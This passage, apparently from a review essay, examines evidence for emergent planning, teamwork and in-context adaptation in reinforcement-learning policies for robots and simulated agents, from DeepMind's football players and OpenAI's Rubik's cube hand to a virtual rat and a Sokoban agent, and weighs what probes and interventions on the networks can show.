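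The set pieces show that the policy takes some account of the opponent, but they do not show that it plans. A planning network would represent possible future moves and use them to choose its current action. A simple rule could produce the same paths by sending the robot to the line between the ball and its own goal whenever the opponent is near the ball. The critic may help explain how the policy acquired such a rule, because training pushes the policy towards actions to which the critic gives high values. In that case, all the looking ahead could have happened during training.

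Kicking a moving ball raises the same issue. The policy receives the ball's velocity as an input, so it could kick the ball correctly without predicting where it will be, even though the behaviour looks like anticipation. Evidence of a plan would have to come from the policy's internal activity. Bush and colleagues found such evidence in their Sokoban agent by reading its plans and then changing them. Haarnoja and colleagues did not examine their policy's internal activity.

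### Cooperation between teammates

An earlier DeepMind project measured the policy's responses more directly and also probed the network. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), Liu, Lever and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to play two against two. The players first learned human-like movement from an hour and 45 minutes of motion recordings. They then practised following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target, with a separate reward for each drill.

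In the full game, the players earned rewards for goals, for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. They earned none for passing or spreading out. Training also kept their behaviour close to the skills they had learned in drills. The game stage lasted 80 billion steps, or about 76 years of simulated time, and took six weeks to run.

At first, both teammates chased the ball. By the end of training, exactly one of them was within 2 metres of it more than 85% of the time. About 6% of touches were passes, and about 40% of those travelled more than 10 metres. Players also moved into better positions to receive passes, according to a measure that analysts use for human football.

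To find out what the policy responded to, Liu and colleagues moved one object $b$, such as the ball or a teammate, to a random place and measured how much the policy's output changed:

$$\text{CPD}(\pi, b) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_{b'}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_b)\big)\right]$$

Here $s_b$ is the original situation, $s_{b'}$ is the same situation with the object moved, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times the effect of moving the teammate and 700 times the effect of moving an opponent. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen below 5 for the teammate and below 10 for an opponent. This shows that the policy itself had become more sensitive to other players, which a critic's estimates can't show. It doesn't show why, since a player that swerved to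 avoid its teammate would also score highly on this measure.

A separate test measured passing. One player started with the ball deep in its own half, and its teammate started on the left or right wing at random. The player kicked towards its teammate's wing 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The figure had risen from below 50% early in training, but the effect is small for a behaviour that looks deliberate in the videos.

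The policy was a recurrent network, so Liu and colleagues could also probe its hidden state. Linear probes predicted whether the player was shooting, and whether its teammate was the closest player to the ball, more accurately from the hidden state than from five time steps of raw observations. They predicted whether the teammate had fallen over more accurately from the raw observations. Some single units were enough to predict whether the player was shooting or on the ground.

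Probes also predicted future events more accurately from the hidden states of stronger players. The ability to predict may help a player win, but stronger players may also produce more orderly games, which are easier to predict. Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of changing the hidden state. A useful experiment would be to reverse the signal for "my teammate is closest to the ball". If both players then chased the ball, that would suggest the division of labour depends on that signal.

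Training comparisons showed that the teamwork did not need its own reward. When the researchers added rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out, most measures of behaviour hardly changed and the teams played worse overall. The drills mattered much more. Without them, players in two of three experiments rolled across the pitch, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands.

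### Herding without a reward for it

Coordination can also arise from much simpler training. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026), Mi, Li and colleagues trained simulated predators and prey. A predator gained a point when it touched its prey, and the prey lost one. The reward also included small penalties for accelerating, turning, and touching the walls in arenas that had them. Prey received no reward for staying together, but they drew closer and faced the same way when predators were present. The policies had three layers of 64 units, so herding of this kind does not need a large network.

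Mi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output, and found that the position of the nearest predator had the largest influence on turning. The prey still lined up when the policy was retrained without the directions their neighbours were facing, but the coordination disappeared when it was retrained without relative positions. The researchers did not report removing only the positions of other prey, which would have helped to show whether the prey respond to one another at all.

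They also built an Agent Response Map, which places an imaginary prey at every point in the arena and records how sharply the policy would turn there. The response changed abruptly along the predators' Voronoi boundary, the set of points where the two nearest predators are equally far away. The prey themselves gathered near this boundary and returned to it after a disturbance. On average they stayed about half as far from it as prey controlled by three older, hand-written flocking models. A herd could therefore form because each animal heads for the same relatively safe line.

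Mi and colleagues conclude that the agents implicitly learn the geometry of their surroundings, but the order of the policy's inputs may be a simpler explanation. The policy receives the predators in order of distance, so the first predator listed changes exactly at the Voronoi boundary. A policy that merely turned away from the first predator listed would also switch direction there, and would tend to steer prey towards the boundary without representing it. Retraining with the predators listed in a fixed order would help separate the two explanations. Neither explains why prey also lined up when there were no predators, and therefore no boundary.

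*Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026) describes another case of agents grouping without being rewarded for it. The simulated foragers began to gather when they could see far enough, and the change was sharp. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore come from what agents can sense, without any change in network size.

### Skild AI's S1

The newest football claim concerns S1, a general-purpose robot model that Skild AI introduced in August 2026. The company's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), published that September, reports that S1 learned football from 140 years of simulated play against recent versions of itself. That is nearly twice the simulated time of Liu and colleagues' game stage, and more than 50 times the total for the OP3. The company states that scoring was the only objective, and that dribbling past defenders, shielding the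 ball and tackling emerged because they helped the policy score.

That description applies only to the self-play. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) reports that S1 first practised kicking, and dribbling at different speeds and in different directions. Each drill had its own reward and a human reference movement. Dribbling is therefore a trained skill, although using it to get past a defender may be new. Shielding and tackling are more likely to be emergent, but this is uncertain because S1's earlier training included videos of people and recordings of people operating robots remotely, and Skild AI does not say whether any of these showed football.

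As evidence, the company published videos from the simulator and of a real humanoid playing, but no success rates, comparison runs or analysis of the network. Humanoids Daily expected a later instalment to describe the methods. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, relays a further claim that early four-player games show passing and coordination. Liu and colleagues' measures would be a good way to check this, especially the share of time that only one teammate is near the ball.

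Outsiders also cannot judge whether S1's size matters, because the company had not published its parameter count at launch, according to DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1*. The tactics are weak evidence that a very large network is necessary, because the small OP3 robot also learned to shield the ball with its body, using a policy of about 170,000 parameters.

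## A robot hand that adapts to the cube it is holding

The OP3's football policy uses about the last eighth of a second of sensor readings, so it cannot retain information for long about a heavy ball or a slippery pitch. OpenAI had already built a robot hand whose policy had a longer memory. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained that policy entirely in simulation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, they reported "emergent meta-learning", meaning that the policy learns during use how the particular cube and hand behave.

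The hand has five fingers and 20 powered joints. An ordinary program works out how to solve the puzzle, and the neural-network policy carries out the moves one at a time. Each move is either a rotation, which turns the top face by 90 degrees, or a flip, which turns the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

The best policy made ten attempts at a sequence of 26 rotations and 17 flips on the real hand. It completed the sequence twice and got at least halfway six times. In these attempts, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the policy had to rely on cameras for the angles as well, it got halfway twice and never finished.

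### A memory, and an ever wider range of worlds

The policy has one ordinary layer of 2,048 units, followed by 1,024 units of a recurrent type called long short-term memory (LSTM). Its 13.9 million parameters are about 80 times as many as the OP3's. Every 0.08 seconds it computes a new hidden state $h$ from the old one and the latest observation $o$:

$$h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h_t, o_t)$$

The observation contains the fingertip positions, the cube's position and orientation, the angles of its faces and the current goal. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed after training, so anything the policy learns during use must be stored in the hidden state. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) also separates adaptation held in memory from adaptation that changes the weights.

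The policy receives a reward for progress towards the current goal, a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. An episode ends after 50 goals, a drop or a long delay.

Training started in a single simulated world with settings measured on the real hand. A procedure called automatic domain randomisation (ADR) then widened the range of worlds. It repeatedly sets one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. After 240 tests at that edge, ADR widens the range if the policy averaged at least 20 goals per episode, and narrows it if the average was 10 or lower. Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall breadth as

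$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the lower and upper limits of property $i$, and $d$ is the number of properties. An increase of 1 means that the ranges have become about 2.7 times as wide on average.

ADR helped policies transfer to the real hand. On the simpler task of turning a plain block, Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy with ADR and another with manually set ranges, using the same network and training time. Over ten trials each on the real hand, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 goals in a row and the other averaged 2.7. Memory may not be the reason, though, because a policy that handled every block in the same cautious way might also transfer well, and the researchers trained no policy without memory for comparison.

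### How much of the adaptation was designed

Akkaya and colleagues define meta-learning narrowly, as updating a belief about what will happen after a given action in a given state. They note that other fields call this online system identification.

The researchers did not reward the hand's policy for identifying the physics of its simulated world or give it the simulator's settings. However, they kept the network recurrent because a policy needs memory to adapt in this way, and they based their approach on RL², an earlier method for training networks with memory to adapt. Two years before, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) had proposed that a recurrent policy could use its memory to infer physical properties without anyone listing them. The reward also favours adaptation, because an episode offers up to 50 goals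 in the same world and a policy that adapts quickly to the cube earns more reward.

Some kind of adaptation was therefore a design aim. The particular content of the memory, such as a record of the cube's size, could still be emergent in the strict sense.

### Wiping the memory and changing the physics

Akkaya and colleagues looked for learning during use by running 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times. After the first flip, the hand got faster until each flip took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first.

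These times come only from trials that reached all 50 flips. Without this restriction, the average could fall even if the policy learned nothing. Suppose half the simulated cubes take 3 seconds per flip, while the other half take 6 seconds and the hand usually drops them early. As the trials with the slower cubes ended, the average would fall from 4.5 seconds towards 3. Counting only completed trials means that the average for each flip covers the same trials.

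The speed-up could still come from the policy learning about the cube, or from the cube lying better in the hand after starting the trial in a random position. To separate these causes, the researchers wiped only the hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips. The next flip took noticeably longer, and then the times fell again. The delay was much smaller than at the start of a trial, so part of the original 1.6 seconds probably came from the cube's starting position. Tests with rotations instead of flips gave similar results.

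Wiping the memory is an intervention, and it is the best evidence in the paper. It shows that the hidden state holds something that makes flips faster, but not that this is knowledge of physics. The policy receives positions but no speeds, so it also needs its memory to estimate how fast the cube is moving and perhaps to track its progress through a flip. A wipe removes all of this at once. A more specific test would replace the hidden state with one from another trial at the same stage of a flip. If the policy slowed down more when the other trial had different physics, stored knowledge of physics would be the likely reason.

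In a second set of trials, the researchers left the memory alone and changed the physics at the same two points. Flips again slowed down and then recovered, but this time the hand also dropped the cube more often. The researchers suggest that the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. This is plausible, but the extra drops could have a simpler cause. Trials that reach ten flips tend to have easy physics, so randomly chosen new physics will often be harder, and even a policy with no memory would then drop the cube more often. Wiping the memory when the physics changed would help decide between these explanations, because it should prevent some of the drops if outdated knowledge causes them.

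The third test disabled a random joint partway through the trial. Failures rose sharply and then gradually declined. The policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was disabled from the start, perhaps because its memory had already adapted to a working hand, or because it had fewer flips to learn about the fault. Even when the fault was present from the start, the policy never fully matched its performance with an undamaged hand.

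The decline in failures is weaker evidence of learning than the flip times are, because the flip times come only from completed trials, while the failure rates include trials that ended early. If some broken joints make a drop almost certain, those trials end early and the failure rate falls among the rest, even if the policy learns nothing. The policy may also have experienced something like a broken joint during training, when a second network with random weights interfered with the hand's commands and could affect some joints more than others.

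### Reading the size of the cube from memory

Akkaya and colleagues then trained probes on the policy's memory. Each probe was a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. It used the LSTM's internal activity to predict whether a property of the simulated world was above or below average. The researchers tested the probes on new worlds.

At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than guessing. Within seconds, the probe for cube size was right more than 80% of the time. The probe for mass reached only 50% to 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The memory of a block-turning policy contained more information about mass. The researchers suggest that this policy needs information about mass because it tosses the block, while the Rubik's cube policy moves its cube more deliberately. They did not test this explanation.

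Another probe predicted which of eight equal bins, each about 2 millimetres wide, contained the cube's size. Random guessing leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. The probe's uncertainty fell by 0.9 bits in under 5 seconds and levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to an even choice between four bins. Its predictions therefore did little more than separate large cubes from small ones.

The researchers conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs. However, they trained this probe only on activity from 4.8 seconds into an episode, so the probe could have missed information that the network stored later or in another form. The 0.9-bit figure also measures the probe's confidence in its predictions, which reflects how much information it recovered only if that confidence was justified.

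The larger problem is that Akkaya and colleagues did not probe an untrained network of the same design as a control. Cube size is easy to infer, because fingertips touching a larger cube are further from its centre, and the policy receives both positions. An LSTM with random weights also mixes recent observations into its hidden state, so a probe might be able to predict the size from that too. The near-chance result at the start of an episode does not rule this out, because the fingers have barely touched the cube by then and the observations contain little information about its size. A probe on the last few seconds of raw observations would have been another useful control.

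The gap between the probe results for size and mass also fits this alternative. Size shows up in the finger positions, while mass shows up only in how the cube moves when pushed. The probes may therefore have measured how visible each property is rather than how much the policy depends on it.

Another result seems to answer this objection. The researchers probed four block-turning policies for block size, and the probes were more accurate on policies trained with broader randomisation. All four networks had the same design, so design alone cannot explain the difference.

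| Policy | Training time | Breadth of randomisation | Average goals in simulation (maximum 50) | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.64 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 4.37 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 0.75 |
| Large | 13.76 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 0.79 |
| XL | Longer, with more computers | 0.305 | 45.0 | 0.83 |

Training time and skill rise with breadth, so any of the three could be responsible. A more skilful policy keeps hold of the block and turns it more, which gives the network better evidence of the block's size. Akkaya and colleagues also do not say whether they used the same range of block sizes for all four policies. If they tested each policy on the range it was trained on, the blocks varied more in size for the later policies, which would make large and small blocks easier to tell apart.

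The researchers already had a policy that could have separated the effect of broader randomisation from that of longer training, but they did not report probing it. Its randomisation ranges were set by hand and were much narrower than the "Large" policy's, yet it trained for almost exactly as long (13.78 days) and scored slightly higher in simulation. If block size had been harder to predict from its memory than from the "Large" policy's, the difference in breadth would have been the likely cause.

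A later paper, *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), examined networks trained by reward on tasks with a known hidden state. In ten cases, a network's memory had looked better than it was because the probe used data from the network's own runs, which visited some states much more than others. Most of the paper's other results held up when the data came from elsewhere. Each of the hand's policies also produced its own data, which is a reason to be careful when comparing probes across them.

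Even a perfect probe would not show whether the policy uses the cube size it stores. The researchers did not change the stored size to see whether the grip changed. They could have calculated the average difference between the policy's memory states for large and small cubes, added that difference to the memory while the hand held a small cube, and checked whether the fingers opened wider.

### Feats without measurements

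Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked it with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several flips and rotations of the cube in each test, but the researchers did not measure how much worse it did. Training had varied the friction of the hand and cube, so the glove was not entirely new to the policy.

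The researchers also saw the hand turn back a face that it had rotated by mistake, and change its grip when a face was stuck. Neither behaviour necessarily requires learning during use. The policy receives the angles of the faces and was rewarded in training for bringing them closer to the goal, which is close to rewarding it for undoing mistakes. The new grip could be a response to the cube slipping a little. The hand also seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling with one face for a long time, and the researchers suggest that the policy had "forgotten" how to flip the cube. Comparing how often the hand dropped the cube after long and short struggles would have been a first check.

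The researchers recorded all 1,024 of the network's memory units for two minutes, grouped units with similar activity, and found four groups that were active during different movements. One group, for example, was active while the hand flipped the cube back towards the palm. The researchers labelled each group after seeing when it was active. They did not test whether disabling a group made the matching movement disappear, so the recordings do not show that the groups control the movements.

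### LocoFormer and unfamiliar bodies

A newer policy adapts to unfamiliar bodies instead of unfamiliar cubes. In *LocoFormer* (September 2025), Liu, Pathak and Agarwal described a walking policy from Skild AI, the company that later introduced S1. They trained it with reinforcement learning on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy receives no description of the body it controls.

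LocoFormer is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It stores its internal activity from earlier steps and uses it to choose the next action, rather than updating a single hidden state at every step. With six layers, this memory can reach back about 18 seconds. LocoFormer keeps the memory after a fall, so it can use information from a failed attempt in the next one.

In simulation, the researchers tested LocoFormer on ten robot models that it had not trained on. They scored each robot from 0 to 1 on how far it got towards a goal. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 at first and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. Practice helped most with TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96.

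In tests on real robots, the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. Another robot, with its lower legs removed, stepped on the spot for 7 to 8 seconds, then began to swing its thighs widely and move forward. A two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt. These are individual demonstrations, without success rates.

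The policy was trained to learn from failed attempts. Each training episode gave it a random amount of time to practice before a final attempt, and the reward covered the whole episode. Walking on three legs is a better candidate for emergence, because none of the generated robots had three legs.

The analysis of LocoFormer's network is less thorough than the analysis of the hand. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal recorded the average output of the second layer while the policy controlled four types of humanoid. The recordings looked alike during the first second and formed separate clusters by 5 seconds. The researchers interpret this as the network building an internal model of each body. However, four different bodies soon move differently and send back different sensor readings, which could separate the clusters even in an untrained network. The researchers trained no probes, reported no test of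 an untrained network, and did not wipe or alter the memory. A simple test would have been to delete the record of the first two attempts by the robot without ankle motors and check whether it fell on the third.

Comparisons with other policies also leave the role of memory uncertain. A transformer with a short memory averaged 0.78, but it also received a description of the robot's body, so it differed from LocoFormer in two ways. A recurrent network trained in the same way scored only 0.37, which suggests that the type of memory matters. The clearest evidence of adaptation comes from the robots' behaviour. Across 50,000 simulated episodes for each length of practice, robots with more practice stayed up longer, even when their physics varied twice as much as in training.

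### Replacing what is stored

Researchers have run the missing kind of test on simpler agents. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained recurrent policies to play video games and find their way through small mazes. In the mazes, the agent sees only the squares around it and keeps its memory across several attempts at the same maze. Once it has found a good route, its hidden state repeats the same loop on every attempt.

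The researchers looked for directions in the hidden state that matched features of the route, such as its length and orientation. They found ten, each with a correlation above 0.7. As a control, they made a randomised network produce the same actions. Its correlations fell sharply after the first three directions, so most of the match came from training.

Li, Wu and colleagues then gave an agent the part of the hidden state that matched the best route and scrambled the rest. The agent mostly skipped exploration and settled on the route after about 50 steps, compared with about 250 normally. When they scrambled only the matching part, the advantage disappeared. The policy therefore uses this part of its memory to choose the route. An equivalent test for the hand would be to insert the memory of a cube the policy had already handled and check whether the first flips were faster. Li, Wu and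 colleagues caution that they have not tested tasks without repeated episodes, and that their method would be difficult to apply to complex robots.

Another approach is to build the belief in. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, gave a policy for handling objects a separate vector $q$ to represent hidden properties, such as where an uneven bar is heaviest. A second network $f$ uses $q$ to predict the outcome of each action. After each attempt, the robot adjusts $q$ to reduce the error in its predictions:

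$$q_{j+1} = q_j - \alpha \nabla_{q}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert f(q_j, a_t, o_t) - E(o_{t+1})\right\rVert^2$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ the observation before it, $E(o_{t+1})$ a compressed version of the observation after it, $T$ the number of past attempts and $\alpha$ the step size. The weights stay fixed. In five simulated tasks, this policy needed fewer attempts than one that simply received a record of past attempts.

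Akkaya and colleagues define meta-learning as updating a belief about what actions will lead to. In this newer policy, $q$ does that by design, because it is there to improve predictions, so the adaptation is not emergent. To show that the hand meta-learns, they would need to show that its memory also updates such a belief. The memory might instead hold something closer to a habit, such as "open the fingers wide", which would also speed up flips and let a probe detect the cube's size, without predicting anything.

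### Whether adaptation needs a large network

Akkaya and colleagues used twice as many network units as they had for their previous hand, but they also changed the simulator, the randomisation and the way observations enter the network. They did not compare networks of different sizes, so their results cannot show that size produced the adaptation. They suggest that a policy learns to adapt when there are too many worlds for it to memorise a separate solution to each. This explanation does not obviously favour large networks either, because a larger network could memorise more.

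Liu, Pathak and Agarwal trained versions of LocoFormer with different numbers of layers. But each extra layer also lets the policy look further back in time, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of network size from that of memory length.

The best evidence that adaptation doesn't require a large network comes from drones. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a recurrent policy with 16 memory units and 2,084 parameters, less than a six-thousandth of the number in the robot hand's policy. They first used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated four-rotor drone. They then trained the small policy to imitate all of them without any input identifying which drone it was flying. To choose the right motor commands, it had to infer from the drone's movements how that drone responded.

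The policy flew ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On one of them, its average error in following a fast figure-of-eight was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a policy trained specifically for that drone. A linear probe on its 16 memory units predicted a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio with an $R^2$ of 0.949, where 1 would be perfect. This probe has the same weakness as the one used on the robot hand, because Eschmann and colleagues report no untrained network for comparison, and the drone's recent velocities and motor commands already contain much of the information needed to predict the ratio.

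Flying a drone is far simpler than turning a Rubik's cube with five fingers, and the small drone policy learned by imitation. The researchers also tried to train a single recurrent policy for all the drones directly with reinforcement learning, but saw no sign that it would succeed. Their result therefore shows that a tiny network can adapt in this way, but not that reinforcement learning alone would produce such a network.

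## A simulated rat studied with the methods of neuroscience

Neuroscientists have studied for decades how the activity of many nerve cells relates to an animal's movements. A trained network is in some ways easier to study than a brain, because researchers can record every unit and change any of them. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat, trained a network to control it, and studied the network much as they would have studied a live rat's brain.

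The simulated rat's body is based on measurements of laboratory rats and has 38 controls for its joints and tendons. The network receives images from a camera on the rat's head, along with information about posture, movement and touch. It learned four tasks by reinforcement learning: running along a corridor with gaps in the floor, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and touching an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. No signal identified the task, so the network had to infer it from the camera images.

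The rat learned to gallop, rear up, jump and spin. The researchers rewarded it for results such as speed along the corridor or orbs collected, so most of these movements are emergent in the strict sense. Climbing is a less clear case, because they first trained a specialist network for the bowl and then weakly pushed the main network to imitate it. The simulated rat galloped at 4 to 5 strides per second, as real rats do, although its movements differed from theirs in detail.

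The network has two main parts, a core and one to three motor layers, which the paper calls policy layers. Both parts use the same type of recurrent layer as the robot hand's memory. The core combines what the rat sees and feels. The motor layers receive the core's output as well as direct sensory information. Training shaped the core to estimate future reward and the motor layers to choose movements. The researchers blocked the training signal for movements from reaching the core.

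### Strategy in one part, movement in the other

To find out what each layer represents, Merel and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from brain research. They sorted the moments of the rat's behaviour into 50 clusters of similar movements and averaged a layer's activity within each cluster. They then calculated how similar this average activity was for every pair of clusters, which gave a table $K$ with 50 rows and 50 columns. A second table, $L$, recorded how similar the movements themselves were. The match between the tables is

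$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, after centring the data. A score near 1 means that movements which resemble each other also produce similar activity in the layer.

The motor layers matched fast features of movement, those that change 5 to 25 times a second, better than the core did. The core matched slow features better than fast ones, and its activity typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in the motor layers changed within a second.

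The researchers then compared the same movements across tasks. Running through the maze and between orbs in the touching task produced similar activity in the motor layers but different activity in the core. They concluded that the core represents the strategy for a particular task, while the motor layers represent movements that several tasks share. Activity in even the last motor layer matched posture and behaviour better than it matched the forces on the joints.

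The designers built in some of this division by training the two parts for different purposes. Merel and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a check that their methods can recover a known design. The wiring may also contribute, because the motor layers receive information about posture directly and so might track fast movements even before training. The researchers did not report the same analysis for an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the division came from learning.

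The number of layers also affected the representations. Networks with one motor layer reused similar activity across tasks more than networks with three, and Merel and colleagues suggest that smaller networks have to share more. Such comparisons of network size are rare, but this one covers how networks represent movements, not whether a behaviour appears.

### Silencing units and replaying their activity

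The researchers also intervened on the network's units during the touching task. In one training run, the rat had developed a habit of reaching the orb with a spinning jump. They picked the units whose activity changed most during this movement and fixed them at their average values between the two touches. Fixing 64 of the 128 units in the last motor layer disrupted the jump. Fixing units in the core usually had little effect, though the rat sometimes jumped and missed the orb.

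This supports the idea that the core directs movements and the motor layers produce them, but disabling half a layer is a crude test because silencing 64 other units in the same layer might also have disrupted the jump.

In the opposite experiment, the researchers recorded a layer's average activity during a movement and wrote it back into the network at another time. This sometimes made the rat spin during the touching task, depending on its posture, and worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. In the core, it rarely produced a spin but sometimes made the rat dash about as if searching the maze.

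The layer where overwriting activity was most effective at producing a spin sits just before the motor commands. Overwriting its activity is close to replaying the commands themselves, so the result provides little evidence about how the network selects a spin, even though producing a chosen movement is usually better evidence than disrupting one.

### Comparing a network with real brains

Five years later, several of the same researchers compared a network with recordings from live rats. For *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) filmed freely moving rats while electrodes recorded from either the motor cortex or part of the striatum, two brain regions involved in movement. They then trained networks to make a simulated rat copy the filmed movements. Each network received the simulated body's current state and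 the real rat's posture over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds, and returned the joint torques needed to follow it, a calculation engineers call inverse dynamics. These movements are not emergent, because the networks learned them from demonstrations.

The researchers tried to predict how often each nerve cell would fire in every 20-millisecond interval, using a formula of the form

$$\log \lambda_t = w^{\top} f_t + b$$

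Here $\lambda_t$ is the expected number of firings, and $f_t$ is either a measured feature of the real rat's movement, such as its posture, or the activity of the network copying that movement. In both brain regions, the network's activity predicted firing better than any feature of movement did, even though the simulated rat copied the real one imperfectly, which put the network at a disadvantage.

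Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues later fixed a software bug that had dropped some of the recorded neuron firings and led them to exclude usable cells (*Author Correction*, 2025). The number of cells included rose from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex, and the conclusions did not change.

The match is consistent with both regions computing something like inverse dynamics, which is how Aldarondo and colleagues interpret it, but it doesn't show that a brain and a network do this in the same way. Every network design they tried gave broadly similar results, so the match doesn't show which design is most like a brain. The network also combines the current posture with the upcoming movement, and such combinations could predict nerve cell activity better than a single feature of movement even if the brain calculates something else.

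An experiment with altered bodies partly addresses this second problem. The researchers trained networks on bodies with half to twice the normal mass, or with heavier or lighter heads. Many of these networks predicted nerve cell activity less well, which suggests that learning to control a realistic body matters. But they also tended to copy the rats' movements less accurately, and that alone could have made the predictions worse.

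For robot controllers, comparing a network with a rat's brain is useful mainly as a source of ideas. Even if the two are similar, researchers still have to test the network itself to find out which activity produces which movement.

### Memory and planning in ForageWorld

Planning is harder to observe than a jump because a simple rule could produce the same path, as with the football robot's blocking. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in ForageWorld, a simulated world where an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The world is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. After each death, it starts again on a new map.

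At each step, the agent earns 0.5 points if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one below half. Its network has 512 recurrent units and about 6.5 million parameters. The network has no built-in planner or model of the world, but it was also trained to report the agent's position relative to its starting point.

Trained agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, then travelled more directly between food patches they had already found. The reward has no term for either behaviour, so both are good candidates for emergent behaviour.

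Agents retrained without a recurrent layer got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, which is evidence that foraging requires memory. A smaller network, with 64 recurrent units and about 550,000 parameters, earned less reward. The researchers used five seeds for each comparison. They compared only overall performance, so the results do not show whether small networks lack the exploratory loops or carry them out less well.

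Simmons-Edler and colleagues next examined 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, the food in this world. The researchers interpret this as a choice based on remembered features of each patch, but there are simpler explanations. A recently visited patch is often nearby, and the statistical model did not include distance. The researchers also identified each decision by looking back 50 steps from a meal, so even an agent wandering at random would seem to prefer patches with more cows, because it would eat there more often.

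The evidence for planning comes from a linear probe on the 512 recurrent units, which predicted where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later more accurately than a baseline calculated from the average distance agents travel. In a later article of the same name, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this result "a strong indicator of planning".

The agent's current position might be enough to predict its future position. An agent near the edge of the map can only stay there or move inwards, and these agents often returned to the start. A network that encodes the agent's current position therefore also contains some information about its future position, whether or not it plans. A better baseline would have predicted the future position from the current position and the last few moves.

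Training had also directly rewarded the network for recording its position. When the researchers removed that objective, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The agents did worse in large arenas, but their patterns of movement hardly changed. The position signal was therefore not emergent, and agents could explore and return to food without a signal that these probes could read. They may have stored their position in another form or relied on something else.

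The researchers did not test whether changing a trained agent's recurrent activity would change where it went. Retraining supports the claim about memory, but decoding is the only evidence for the claim about planning.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues did carry out this kind of test on their Sokoban agent. They made levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short route. For each square, their probes had learned a direction $w_k$ in the network's activity for each possible plan $k$, such as "enter this square from the left" or "never enter this square". The researchers added the "never" direction to squares on the short route and a direction of travel at the start of the long one:

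$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the activity that represents the square at column $x$ and row $y$. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. Random changes of similar size had this effect in 28% to 34% of cases. Similar edits to the planned path of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The agent still solved the puzzle, so the edits had redirected its behaviour rather than simply breaking the network.

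Other evidence suggests the agent works out its plan step by step. When the researchers made it wait for five moves at the start of a level, the plan their probes decoded became more accurate during the wait. The agent's ability to benefit from extra time appeared at about the same stage of training as the decoded plans.

The network's design was well suited to planning, because its memory has the same layout as the board and it performs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a more ordinary network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in other environments. The test would be harder to run in ForageWorld, because the map changes with every life and the network there has no square-by-square memory to edit.

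### Following a robot arm through training

Bush and colleagues tracked their agent's plans during training, and Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a physical robot in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*. They built a flexible arm with artificial muscles that contract when an electric current heats them. A network with 512 recurrent units learned in simulation to move the tip of the arm to a series of targets. On the real arm, its average error was below 5 millimetres.

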